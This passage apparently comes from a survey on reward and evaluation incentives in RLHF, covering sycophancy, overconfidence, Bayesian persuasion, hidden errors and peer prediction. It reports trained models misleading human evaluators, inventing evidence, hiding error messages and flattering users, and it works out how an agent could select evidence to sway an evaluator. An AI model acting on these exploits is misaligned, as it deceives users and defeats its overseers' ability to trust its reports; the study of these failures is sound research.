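This is the expected score under the linear rule, so the agent gains by exaggerating. The argument doesn't require the rival's forecasts to be evenly spread. Let $F(r)$ be the chance that the rival's forecast is below $r$, and suppose it is the same whether or not the event happens. The agent's chance of winning is then $(1-p)+(2p-1)F(r)$, which never falls as $r$ rises if the agent thinks the event more likely than not. Asking raters to compare Brier scores wouldn't change which forecast wins, because the forecast closer to the outcome always has the better Brier score.

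Lichtendahl and Winkler analysed this incentive in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (2007). *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (2024) finds that the distortion can persist in larger contests, although forecasters stay close to the truth under some conditions. Witkowski and colleagues quote a contestant who built one model to predict the games and another to predict his competitors' submissions.

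Comparisons can still be proper if three conditions hold. Raters know the outcome $a$, the log odds of their choices are proportional to the difference in a strictly proper score $S$, and the reward model receives the outcome along with the report. In symbols, raters who know the outcome prefer $r$ to $r'$ with probability

$$\sigma\big(k\,[S(r,a)-S(r',a)]\big),$$

where $k$ measures how decisively they react to a difference in score. The fitted reward is then $k\,S(r,a)$ plus a term that doesn't depend on the report, so the honest report has the highest expected reward.

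Withholding the outcome from the reward model can undo this. For example, raters might compare an honest report of 0.7 with a claim of certainty under the Brier rule with $k=20$. When the event happens, certainty scores 0.09 better and raters choose it 86 per cent of the time. When it doesn't, certainty scores 0.51 worse and raters almost never choose it. If the event happens in 70 per cent of such cases, raters choose certainty in 60 per cent of the comparisons, so a reward model without access to the outcomes gives it the higher reward. A reward model with access would reward certainty 1.8 more than the honest report when the event happens and 10.2 less when it doesn't, or 1.8 less on average. With less decisive raters ($k=1$), certainty is chosen in only 48 per cent of the comparisons, so the honest report gets the higher reward even without the outcomes.

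Developers who have the outcomes can also skip the comparisons and use a proper score as the reward, as Damani and colleagues did. *Rewarding Doubt* (2025) takes the same approach.

### Agreeing with the user

In ordinary preference data, raters often don't know the outcome, and the prompt may contain the user's opinion. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to endorse what a user believes even when it is false. A 2024 study by Sharma and colleagues, cited by Shapira and colleagues, found that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, even after allowing for truthfulness and other qualities. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) describes the effect in a widely used product, GPT-4o, recounting that OpenAI withdrew an update in April 2025 after the model became excessively flattering.

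A user who states an opinion gives the agent information about its evaluator. Suppose half of all users believe "yes" and half believe "no", and raters prefer the answer that agrees with the user 70 per cent of the time. We can write the fitted rewards as 0.42 for agreeing and -0.42 for disagreeing. An agent that doesn't know the user's opinion expects 0 from either answer, so it gains nothing by lying. An agent that knows the opinion can always earn 0.42 by agreeing, which is its evaluator-modelling gain. When it thinks the user is mistaken, it also has a misreport gain of 0.85, because agreeing earns that much more than answering truthfully.

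Real prompts have many possible answers, some that endorse the user's mistake and some that correct it. Shapira and colleagues prove that if raters' choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, endorsing answers have a higher average reward than correcting ones exactly when the average log odds of preferring the endorsing answer are positive. This average is over pairs with one answer of each kind.

This average may not predict the effect of stronger training. Suppose the starting policy produces ten endorsing answers, all equally likely, and one correction. Raters prefer each of nine endorsing answers to the correction 60 per cent of the time, but they prefer the tenth, which is absurd, only 1 per cent of the time. The log odds are 0.41 for each of the nine and -4.6 for the tenth, so the average is slightly negative, and very light training would make endorsement rarer. Stronger training drops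 the absurd answer and favours the other nine, so at $\beta=1$ endorsement is already more common than at the start.

Shapira and colleagues also tested public reward models on factual questions to which they had added a user's mistaken belief, for example "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each prompt they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The endorsing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts, so on most prompts the reward models favoured correcting the user. The researchers then let a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers made endorsement more common on the prompts where the reward favoured it, and rarer on the others.

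Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, ran a stricter test on five reward models. They kept only the questions on which a reward model gave the right answer the highest reward when the user made no suggestion. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the reward models favoured it on 24 to 63 per cent of these questions. An inability to identify the right answer doesn't explain this result, because the reward models had scored it highest without the suggestion.

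Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters might favour agreement because they find supportive answers more pleasant or because they share the user's mistake. If shared mistakes matter much, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. They offer this as a conjecture and didn't test it.

They also derive a remedy, which subtracts a penalty from the reward of any answer that endorses a false belief. The penalty is just large enough to stop training from making such endorsements more common. To apply it, developers need a reliable detector of agreement and a way to tell which users are mistaken. The policy being trained may also learn to exploit the detector's errors. Fein and colleagues tried to remove the bias from the reward models by deleting the component of their activations that tracks agreement. This couldn't reduce agreement with users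 who were wrong without making the models worse in other ways, such as reducing agreement with users who were right.

### Sounding sure

Preference rewards also reward an agent for stating more confidence than it has. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024), Leng, Huang and colleagues attached different confidence scores to the same answer. Reward models consistently gave a higher reward to the version with the higher score, whether raters had originally chosen or rejected the answer. Language models also stated higher confidence after training on human preferences than before.

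If a reward rises with stated confidence whether or not the answer is correct, a model maximises it by claiming certainty, whatever it believes. Such a reward is further from proper than the linear rule, which favours low confidence in an answer that is probably wrong.

The bias persists in newer reward models. Fein and colleagues compared plain answers with the same answers prefixed with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". All five reward models preferred a plain wrong answer to a hedged wrong one. When the researchers hedged only the correct answer, the models' accuracy at picking it fell by 22.6 per cent on average. An agent that honestly says it is unsure therefore loses reward even when its answer is right.

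The penalty for hedging was easier to remove than sycophancy. Fein and colleagues deleted the component of the activations that separates hedged answers from plain ones, and the penalty shrank in all five reward models. Each model still preferred the plain version on questions it had answered correctly, but now preferred the hedged version on questions it had got wrong. Average accuracy on a general test of reward models stayed at 70.1 per cent. However, correcting one bias can shift the problem to another. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites an experiment in which a policy trained to exploit either sycophancy or a preference for long answers also became worse on the other.

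Leng and colleagues retrained the reward model on pairs that differed only in stated confidence, so that it scored high confidence above low on answers that raters had chosen and low above high on answers they had rejected. With one eight-billion-parameter model, this lowered the calibration error on school mathematics problems by 6.44 points and raised accuracy by 2.73 points compared with ordinary preference training. The method is easier to apply because it needs no reference answers, but it ties confidence to whether raters would choose the answer. Where most raters prefer a false answer, the reward is highest for giving it confidently.

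Their second method leaves the reward model alone and adjusts the reward by

$$2\,(\hat r-\Delta)(s-0.5),$$

where $\hat r$ is the reward for the answer without its confidence score, $\Delta$ is a running average of such rewards, and $s$ is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. This also lowered calibration error in their tests. But the adjustment is linear in $s$, so an agent that can predict whether its answer will beat the average does best by stating 0 or 1.

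### A disputed experiment on misleading evaluators

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether a flawed reward leads to a policy that fools people. In one task, a language model answered questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. They trained it separately with two reward models, one fitted to human judgements of similar arguments and the other to general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' answers. In the other task, the model wrote programs, and the reward was 1 if a program passed the problem's two simplest tests, which imitated how their evaluators checked code.

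They then hired 35 people to judge the answers, with 3 minutes for each, and 10 students to judge the programs, with 10 minutes for each. The table shows how their judgements changed after training. A false positive is a wrong output that the evaluator accepts as correct.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
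| Questions, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Training barely made the outputs more correct. The trained models invented more convincing evidence for wrong answers and wrote programs that were harder to read. Some wrong programs passed every test the evaluators wrote for them.

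The payments to the programming evaluators were also flawed, because they rewarded overstating confidence. A correct verdict given with full confidence earned 9 dollars, a wrong one given with full confidence earned 1 dollar, and admitting uncertainty earned 2. An evaluator with a 50% chance of being right would therefore earn 5 dollars on average by claiming certainty. Wen and colleagues intended to discourage evaluators from answering that they were unsure, and they warn against treating the stated confidence as a true probability. The figures in the table depend only on which verdict the evaluators favoured.

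In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code and found that the reward models never received the passage. The policy received a piece of it, but in about 86 to 88 per cent of cases that piece was too short to contain the information needed to find the correct answer. About a third of the programming prompts were also cut short.

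They repeated the training for one of the three settings, the questions with general preferences, using a newer language model and supplying the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent, whereas it had stayed at about 50 per cent in the original study. When they kept the newer model but shortened the passages again, accuracy remained close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They didn't repeat the study with human evaluators. They accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and doubt only that the experiment shows how often models act on it in ordinary training.

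Wen and colleagues replied to *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a forum version of the criticism. They say they withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model because people with little time can't check a long document, and that many companies cut long inputs. Their experiment is best read as evidence about evaluators who can't check the answer. A reward model without the passage can only judge how plausible an argument sounds, so a truthful argument has no advantage over an equally plausible false one.

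### Better-informed evaluators

One possible remedy is to give evaluators more expertise, better tools and reference answers. The evidence is clearest for reference answers. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their wrong outputs misled people far less often. The higher accuracy that Chandna and colleagues obtained with full passages also supports this remedy, although they changed the language model and had it reason before answering as well. For tasks with checkable answers, developers now often replace the learned reward model with right-or-wrong grading, as *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) describes.

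The evidence that expertise and tools help is weaker. The programming evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study had experience with Python and could write and run their own tests. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, but still made more mistakes. In one example, the trained model's program passed all the evaluator's tests but only 26.8 per cent of the full set. The study didn't compare evaluators of different ability, so it can't show how much it would have helped to use more expert evaluators.

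Smaller changes to the rating task may also help. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that hurried raters judge by superficial features, and that a forced choice can hide a rater's lack of any real preference. It recommends asking about specific qualities separately, or telling raters how to weigh them, such as putting accuracy before fluency.

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, better information makes the truthful answer to a question earn more only if it brings the share of raters who prefer the false answer below half. Cutting that share from 70 to 60 per cent reduces the reward gap from 0.85 to 0.41, but the false answer still earns more. Misreport gains can therefore be large even when raters are accurate on average. If raters are right about most questions but 70 per cent of them share a misconception about one topic, an agent that recognises the topic still gains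 0.85 by repeating the misconception.

Developers cannot supply a reference answer for many questions. For these, *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) proposes rewarding a model's answer according to how much it helps predict another model's answer.

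## What can an agent gain by choosing which evidence to show?

An agent can earn reward by repeating a rater's false belief. It can also earn reward from an evaluator whose beliefs are sound, without writing anything false, by choosing which evidence to show. For example, a coding agent can choose which tests to run on its program, and an agent that answers medical questions can choose which trials to cite. Economists study such choices in the theory of Bayesian persuasion, which describes how a sender chooses what evidence a rational receiver will see in order to influence the receiver's decision.

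### The prosecutor and the judge

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) starts with a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. Both kinds of mistake are equally bad for her, so she convicts if she thinks the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. She and the prosecutor both initially put that probability at 0.3. The prosecutor then chooses how to investigate, which includes whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order and what to ask an expert. The judge knows what he chose, and the law requires him to report the full result.

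Without an investigation, the judge always acquits. If the investigation always reveals the truth, she convicts in 30 per cent of cases. The prosecutor does better with an investigation that clears only some of the innocent. It returns "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for 3/7 of the innocent ones, which gives the following results in 100 cases.

| Defendants | Result "guilty" | Result "innocent" |
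|---|---|---|
| 30 guilty | 30 | 0 |
| 70 innocent | 30 | 40 |

Half of the defendants with the result "guilty" are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict. So she convicts 60 people, although she knows that 70 of the 100 defendants are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to win convictions. (If she required a probability of guilt slightly above 0.5, he would design an investigation that cleared slightly more of the innocent.) Her verdicts would all be right with full disclosure, but here only 70 are, the same number as if she had acquitted everyone without hearing any evidence.

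The same numbers apply to a reviewer who approves a program if she thinks it is at least 50 per cent likely to be correct. Suppose 30 per cent of an agent's programs are correct, and the agent picks tests that all the correct programs and 3/7 of the incorrect ones pass. The reviewer then approves 60 per cent of the programs instead of 30, even though everything in the test report is true.

### The size of the gain

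Evidence can't push a rational evaluator's belief in one direction on average. If some results make her more confident of guilt, others must make her less confident, and the average of her possible later beliefs, weighted by how likely each is, equals the belief she started with. Kamenica and Gentzkow call this condition Bayes plausibility. In the example, she ends up certain of innocence with probability 0.4 and at 0.5 with probability 0.6:

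$$0.4\times 0+0.6\times 0.5=0.3.$$

Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that the sender can design an investigation to produce any distribution of later beliefs whose average equals the prior belief. For instance, to leave the judge at belief 0.5 with probability 0.6, the investigation must return "guilty" for an innocent defendant with probability $0.5\times 0.6/0.7=3/7$, where 0.7 is the prior probability of innocence.

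This turns the search for the best evidence into a problem about the shape of a graph. Let $v(\mu)$ be the agent's reward when the evaluator's belief is $\mu$. For the prosecutor, $v$ is 0 below 0.5 and 1 from there on. By splitting the evaluator's belief between two values, the agent can reach any point on the straight line between the corresponding points of the graph. The most it can expect is therefore the height of the lowest concave curve that never falls below $v$, a construction known as concavification. For the prosecutor, this curve $V$ rises as $2\mu$ up to a belief of 0.5 and stays at 1 afterwards. At the starting belief of 0.3 its height is 0.6, so the gain over showing nothing is

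$$V(0.3)-v(0.3)=0.6-0=0.6.$$

Full disclosure moves the belief to either 0 or 1 and gives 0.3, so choosing the evidence gains 0.3 over showing everything. If we treat full disclosure as the honest report, this is a misreport gain, but an unusual one, because the agent chooses how to gather evidence before it knows the result and then reports the result faithfully.

The prosecutor gains because the judge's verdict is yes or no. Slightly unfavorable evidence doesn't hurt him, because the judge was going to acquit anyway, while enough favorable evidence makes her convict. If $v$ is convex, full disclosure is the agent's best policy. If the reward is the evaluator's probability that the work is right, $v$ is a straight line, and no selection of evidence raises the expected reward. A designer could therefore remove the prosecutor's gain by basing the reward on the evaluator's probability instead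 of a verdict, provided that the evaluator knows how the agent chose its evidence. The agent would then have no incentive either to hide evidence or to reveal it.

A prosecutor also gains from knowing which judge he faces. Suppose half of all judges convict when the probability of guilt is at least 0.5, and the other half only when it is at least 0.75. A prosecutor who knows which kind he faces wins 60 per cent of cases before the lenient judges and 40 per cent before the strict ones, or 50 per cent on average. One who doesn't know does best by aiming for 0.75 every time, which wins 40 per cent of cases, so the evaluator-modelling gain is 0.1.

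### When the evaluator doesn't know the policy

The judge interprets the evidence correctly because she knows which investigation the prosecutor committed to. Kamenica and Gentzkow give real cases where this assumption is reasonable. Medical journals, for example, require researchers to register a clinical trial's design before enrolling anyone, and schools publish their grading policies.

Raters of AI outputs are rarely in that position. They see a finished answer, but not the searches and tests the agent could have run or how it chose among them. Training also keeps changing the policy, so a rater's understanding of how an early version picks its evidence might soon be out of date.

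An evaluator who misjudges the policy can lose much more than the judge does. If a reviewer assumes that the agent's tests catch every fault, the agent can get all its programs approved by running only trivial tests. The reviewer is then right about 30 programs in 100, but would have been right about 70 if she had rejected them all. Her average belief that a program is correct rises from 0.3 to 1, which Bayes plausibility would rule out if she understood the policy. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that no other form of communication with a rational receiver gives the sender more than their model does, but that limit doesn't hold for a reviewer who trusts the tests too much.

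Even a suspicion of tampering can make it impossible to persuade a rational evaluator. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* models a central bank whose report follows announced rules with some probability and is otherwise whatever a political leader wants. The firm reading the report can't tell which. Suppose, similarly, that the prosecutor's investigation runs as designed with probability $x$ and otherwise returns "guilty" regardless of the facts. The judge will convict on that result only if at most 3/7 of innocent defendants receive it, so $x$ must be at least 4/7. If it is, the prosecutor can compensate with a stricter design and still win 60 per cent of cases. Otherwise, the judge ignores the result and acquits everyone.

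### When silence counts as bad news

Disclosure theory is more hopeful. In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom considered senders who can withhold evidence but can't forge it. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) explains the argument as it applies to firms. The firm with the best news discloses it, so the audience infers that a silent firm doesn't have the best news. The firm with the second-best news then has a reason to disclose too, and so on for firms with worse news.

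Suppose an agent has a verified test score from 1 to 5, each equally likely, which it can show or withhold, and its reward equals the score the evaluator expects. If the evaluator expected the average score, 3, from a silent agent, agents with a 4 or a 5 would show their scores. Silent agents would then have a 1, 2 or 3. The evaluator would expect their average, 2, so an agent with a 3 would show its score too. That would lower the expected score of a silent agent to 1.5, so an agent with a 2 would also show its score. Only an agent with a 1 gains nothing by showing its score, so the evaluator can infer a 1 from silence. Economists call this process unravelling.

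Agents with low scores can gain by staying silent if the evaluator can't tell whether an agent has any evidence. Suppose half of all agents never took the test. The evaluator's best estimate after silence is then about 2.6, so agents with a 1 or a 2 do better by not disclosing. Even if every agent took the test, some stay silent when disclosing reduces their payoff. If it takes off 0.6 points, an agent with a 2 gets 1.4 by disclosing and 1.5 by staying silent. If agents can forge scores, a disclosed 5 doesn't show that the agent earned a 5.

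The agent also has to know what would impress the evaluator and be able to benefit from a good impression. *Silence is Safest* concerns audiences whose preferences are uncertain, so the same fact might please one reader and put off another. A buyer with market power may use what a seller discloses to set a price that leaves the seller no better off.

People also tend to be less suspicious than the argument requires. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran a laboratory disclosure game. Senders showed good news and withheld bad news, and how much they withheld depended closely on how they expected receivers to react. Those expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers weren't sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback. Raters don't get that feedback if they never learn whether the work they approved was any good.

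Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the prosecutor does just as well if he sees the result in private and may withhold it, as long as he can't forge it and the judge knows which investigation he ran. A perfectly sceptical judge forces him to reveal the results he has, but he has already chosen an investigation that clears too few of the innocent. Milgrom (2008), in *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, gives the example of a furnace salesman with a chart of projected lifetime costs. A suspicious customer can ask for his other charts, but not for comparisons he deliberately never made. An evaluator who wants full information therefore has to choose the tests herself.

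### Hidden errors and wasteful proof

Earlier theoretical work on RLHF assumed that evaluators see everything that happens. Lang and colleagues dropped that assumption, and their paper appears to be the first to formally state the problem of RLHF evaluators who see only part of what happens. A policy's apparent value is what its runs seem worth to an evaluator who sees only the log. Standard RLHF favours the policy with the highest apparent value, whatever its true value.

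Lang and colleagues define two failures, both measured against a reference policy. A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if it makes the evaluator overestimate its runs more and has a higher apparent value. It shows *overjustification* if it makes the evaluator underestimate its runs less but has a lower true value, because it gives up something valuable to look good. They prove that if events fully determine the log, and training and the true objective favour different policies, the trained policy shows at least one of these failures compared with the policy that is best under the true objective.

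The graphics-driver example includes a case of each. The agent has earned 1 point for installing the drivers and may now try to install another package, CUDA. Success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 5, or 6 if the agent hides the error message. When the log doesn't mention CUDA, the evaluator can't tell whether the agent never tried to install it or failed and hid the error. The table compares a trusting evaluator, who puts the probability of a hidden failure at 0.5, with a suspicious one, who puts it at 0.9. The installation is also much less likely to succeed in the second case.

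| What the agent does next | True value: 50% chance of success, trusting evaluator | Apparent value | True value: 10% chance of success, suspicious evaluator | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1.0 | -2.0 | 1.0 | -4.4 |
| Installs, logs any error | 3.5 | 3.5 | -2.5 | -2.5 |
| Installs, hides any error | 3.0 | 4.5 | -3.4 | -2.9 |

The best course is to install CUDA and log any error, but the trusting evaluator scores hiding errors 1 point higher. This is deceptive inflation: a hidden failure leaves the same log as stopping, so the evaluator gives it partial credit because the agent may have stopped. With these values, hiding errors scores higher unless the evaluator puts the chance of a hidden failure above 5/6, so an evaluator who puts it at 80 per cent still rewards hiding.

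With the suspicious evaluator, the agent should stop, because the installation will probably fail. But stopping looks very bad to this evaluator, so training favours attempting it openly. The agent gives up 3.5 points of true value to show that it has nothing to hide, which is overjustification. Unravelling depends on evaluators treating silence as bad news, and here that suspicion makes the outcome worse.

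An evaluator who knew the policy and reasoned perfectly would make neither mistake. Lang and colleagues, who call this case unrealistic, show that her judgements of each policy would average to its true value. This follows from Bayes plausibility, because she reports expected values and has no threshold for the agent to exploit.

Their more practical suggestion is to include the evaluator's beliefs in the model that learns from her choices. They tried this with a simulated evaluator whose beliefs they knew exactly, and it found the best policy in three of four test cases where standard RLHF had not, though they attributed one of the three to luck. It failed in the table's first case, where the policy kept hiding errors. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent had arranged to hide errors, so the evaluator's choices can't reveal which kind of success she values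 more, however many comparisons she makes.

### Language models that persuade

These theoretical models describe what an ideal agent could gain. Several recent experiments test or train language models as persuaders, usually with a second model as the audience.

In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) took claims from four collections of human debates and measured how far a sender could move a receiver on a seven-point scale from "strongly oppose" to "strongly support". The receiver was Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. The senders were all models that are now old. The strongest, DeepSeek-R1, moved the receiver by 0.23 points with a single message and by 1.27 over three rounds. Cheng and You then trained a three-billion-parameter sender, using the receiver's change of stance as the reward. Training increased the shift it produced over three rounds from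 0.21 to 0.38 points. The shift also rose with Mistral-7B, a receiver not used in training, from 1.34 to about 1.6, so the improvement wasn't limited to the receiver the sender had trained on.

The gains depended heavily on which model received the message. With a single message, DeepSeek-R1 moved Mistral-7B by 1.48 points, more than six times as far as it moved Llama. In a check run by Cheng and You, 45 people reviewed 149 transcripts of the Llama receiver and found its shifts mostly reasonable in direction and size. However, the senders wrote free text, and the reward didn't depend on whether that text was true, so the experiment measures persuasion in general more than the selective use of true evidence.

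*Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tried to supply the missing commitment in conversation by having the persuader state how likely it is to be honest. A car seller might say that if the car is bad, he will lie about it 80 per cent of the time. The persuader then guides the listener through the inference. When the persuader had the listener's prior beliefs and payoffs, DeepSeek-V3.1 succeeded in 98 per cent of cases with this method and 58 per cent with ordinary persuasion. When both sides had to infer them from the story, the method succeeded in 87 per cent of cases and ordinary persuasion in 84 per cent, though a version of the method in everyday language reached 96 per cent.

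The seller can state odds and not keep to them. A buyer who starts at even odds and believes the seller's figure will put the chance of a good car at 56 per cent once the seller calls it good. If the seller actually calls every car good, the chance is still 50 per cent. The judge was protected by knowing the persuader's true policy. When the persuader only describes the policy, that description also has to be checked.

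*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, October 2026) is the closest study to the prosecutor example. The researchers built 1,221 games from criminal trials held at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. A model plays the prosecutor and receives a fixed list of evidence, and a larger model plays a juror who states a probability of conviction after each of three turns. The reward is the rise in that probability, plus a small bonus for correct formatting. They trained two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, on 1,121 of the games and tested them on the other 100.

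Against a stubborn juror whose probability started at 0.1, training increased the average rise in probability from 0.49 to 0.86 for the smaller model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the larger. Invented evidence went from about one claim per game to more than six, although the models could have achieved the same results by choosing well from the evidence list. The number of distinct misaligned strategies, such as misrepresentation and pressure on the juror to change her mind, rose by more than 25 per cent. The smaller model invented evidence in 73 per cent of games after training against a neutral juror and in nearly all games after training against a stubborn one. Invented evidence also became more common in two settings absent from training, selling a house and giving nutrition advice.

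A juror who understood how the prosecutor chose its claims wouldn't expect their belief to move from 0.1 to 0.96 on average. Either the actual juror took the arguments at face value or the assigned starting belief was far too low for these cases. Either way, the limit set by Bayes plausibility no longer applies, and a reward for changing beliefs can reward inventing evidence as well as selecting it. Across 8,800 games, misrepresentation, pressure and invented evidence were among the strategies most strongly associated with convincing the juror, after adjustment for the case and the set-up. Logical argument was also associated with success and was rewarded in the same way.

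The models seem to have believed some of the claims they invented, so those claims weren't deceptive in the sense defined earlier. Wei and colleagues showed the models their own invented claims and asked whether each was true. As training went on, the models got worse at recognising the inventions, and they did worse still when asked in the role of prosecutor.

The most effective remedy Wei and colleagues tested was to subtract 0.3 from the reward for each misaligned strategy that a judging model found. This cut the number of such strategies by 56.7 per cent in the smaller model and 55.3 per cent in the larger, but also made the models less persuasive than under the plain reward. The penalty worked better on coercion than on distortion. The same model served as judge and juror, so a distortion that fooled the juror may also have escaped the penalty. Instructions listing the forbidden strategies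 helped at first, but the effect faded as training on the plain reward continued. Wei and colleagues also trained the models to detect invented evidence. They learned to do this almost perfectly but still used nearly as many misaligned strategies as before.

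## Can answers be scored against each other when no one knows the truth?

When nobody knows the correct answer to a question, an evaluator can still ask several agents and compare their answers. Peer prediction schemes score each agent's report by how well it predicts other agents' reports. Researchers developed these schemes for product reviews and paid online judgements, where a website collects opinions it can't verify.

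### Why paying for agreement fails

The simplest scheme gives each of two agents 1 point if their answers match. Suppose both examine the same program, and each sees either "yes" (it works) or "no". Both see "yes" with probability 0.6, and both see "no" with probability 0.1. Each of the two mixed cases has probability 0.15, so each agent sees "yes" 75 per cent of the time.

An agent that sees "no" expects an honest peer to say "yes" with probability 0.15/0.25, or 0.6. It therefore earns 0.4 points on average by reporting "no" and 0.6 by reporting "yes", a misreport gain of 0.2. An agent that sees "yes" has no reason to lie, because an honest peer agrees with it 80 per cent of the time. If both agents follow these incentives, they always say "yes", and the evaluator never hears about a fault.

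Some methods for training language models reward agreement in this way. For example, test-time reinforcement learning samples several answers from a model and rewards the most common one (described in Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026, *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*).

### Scoring the forecast behind a report

In *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004) replaced agreement with a proper scoring rule. The agent still reports only "yes" or "no". The evaluator, who must know the probabilities above, assumes the report is honest, uses it to forecast the peer's report, and scores that forecast against what the peer actually reports.

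In the example, a report of "yes" counts as a forecast that the peer will say "yes" with probability 0.8, and a report of "no" counts as a forecast of 0.6. An agent that saw "no" believes the probability is 0.6, so under a strictly proper rule it does best by reporting "no", and honesty is therefore an equilibrium.

One version uses the logarithmic rule and subtracts a baseline:

$$\ln P(\text{peer's report}\mid\text{own report})-\ln P(\text{peer's report}).$$

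| Own report | Peer says "yes" | Peer says "no" |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.065 | -0.223 |
| "No" | -0.223 | 0.470 |

Agreeing on "no" earns a much larger reward than agreeing on "yes" because "no" is rarer. An agent that saw "no" now expects 0.054 from honestly reporting "no" and -0.051 from reporting "yes", so honesty is better by 0.105. The baseline doesn't affect this difference because it doesn't depend on the agent's own report.

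The scheme can also reward effort. If its peer is honest, an agent that says "yes" without examining the program scores -0.007 on average, while one that examines it and reports honestly scores 0.019. As Miller and colleagues point out, the evaluator can multiply all the scores until the difference outweighs the effort of looking.

### Blind agreement

Honest reporting is only one of the equilibria. If one agent always reports "no", the other's best report is also "no", and both receive 0.470 every time, about 25 times the honest average. Always reporting "yes" is another equilibrium, in which each agent receives 0.065. Agents in these uninformative equilibria receive more than honest agents do, even though they don't look at the program.

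Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, solve this by giving each agent several tasks. An agent earns one point for agreeing with a peer on a task, minus the rate at which they would be expected to agree by chance, estimated from their answers on other tasks. In the example, honest agents agree on the same program 70 per cent of the time and would match on two different programs 62.5 per cent of the time, so each earns 0.075 points per task on average. Agents that always say "yes" agree every time, but they would also match on different programs every time, so they earn nothing.

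This subtraction also removes the original reason to lie. The peer says "yes" 75% of the time, so over many tasks each "yes" from the agent adds an average of 0.75 to the amount subtracted, and each "no" adds 0.25. An agent that saw "no" therefore nets 0.4 - 0.25 = 0.15 by answering honestly and 0.6 - 0.75 = -0.15 by lying.

Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that making a full effort and reporting honestly is an equilibrium and that no other equilibrium pays more. They also prove that honest effort is essentially the only equilibrium if each task has some chance, however small, of including a trusted agent, one that reports honestly and is right more than half the time. This holds even if the evaluator doesn't know which agents are trusted. They prove these results for yes-or-no tasks, assuming that an agent who makes no effort guesses at random and that one who tries is right at least half the time.

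### The Bayesian truth serum

Miller and colleagues' scheme and Dasgupta and Ghosh's scheme both need a baseline for how common each answer is. Prelec's *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (2004) gets this baseline from the respondents, who each give an answer and predict how others will answer. An answer's score is the logarithm of the ratio of its actual frequency to the geometric mean of everyone's predictions for it. A second score uses a proper scoring rule to reward accurate predictions. The evaluator doesn't need to know any probabilities beforehand.

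To apply this to the example, suppose a large crowd examines the program. There is a 5/8 probability that 90 per cent of the crowd sees "yes" and a 3/8 probability that only half does. These figures give any two members the same joint probabilities as before. Those who see "yes" predict that 80 per cent of answers will be "yes", and those who see "no" predict 60 per cent.

Someone who sees "no" thinks it 75 per cent likely that the crowd is evenly split. If it is, half the answers are "no" but the average prediction for "no" is only 28 per cent, so each "no" scores 0.57. Averaged over both cases, the person expects 0.24 from an honest "no" and -0.21 from "yes", even though they expect most people to say "yes". Prelec therefore describes truthful answers as optimal even for respondents who believe they are in the minority.

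If everyone gives the same answer and predicts that they will, the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is zero, so blind agreement again earns nothing. Dasgupta and Ghosh note, however, that the guarantee holds only as the number of respondents grows without limit. A later version, the robust truth serum, works for small groups but gives blind agreement the highest possible reward.

### Mutual information

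Yuqing Kong and Grant Schoenebeck later described much of this family in terms of mutual information, which measures how much knowing one report reduces uncertainty about another. Mutual information equals the average of the score in the previous table if the probabilities come from the agents' actual reports. Knowing a constant report doesn't reduce uncertainty about any other report, so its mutual information with each of them is zero.

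Partial dishonesty also lowers the mutual information between reports. In the example, it is 0.019 when both agents are honest, and falls to 0.008 if one agent says "yes" on half the occasions when it saw "no". This follows from the data processing inequality, which states that transforming a signal can't increase the information it carries about something else. An evaluator may need reports on many tasks to estimate the probabilities used to calculate mutual information, though Kong's *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks* (2019) is about keeping the number of tasks fixed.

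The table gives the average payment per agent in the example when everyone follows the same strategy.

| Scheme | All honest | All always say "yes" | All always say "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment for agreement | 0.700 | 1 | 1 |
| Peer prediction with fixed probabilities | 0.019 | 0.065 | 0.470 |
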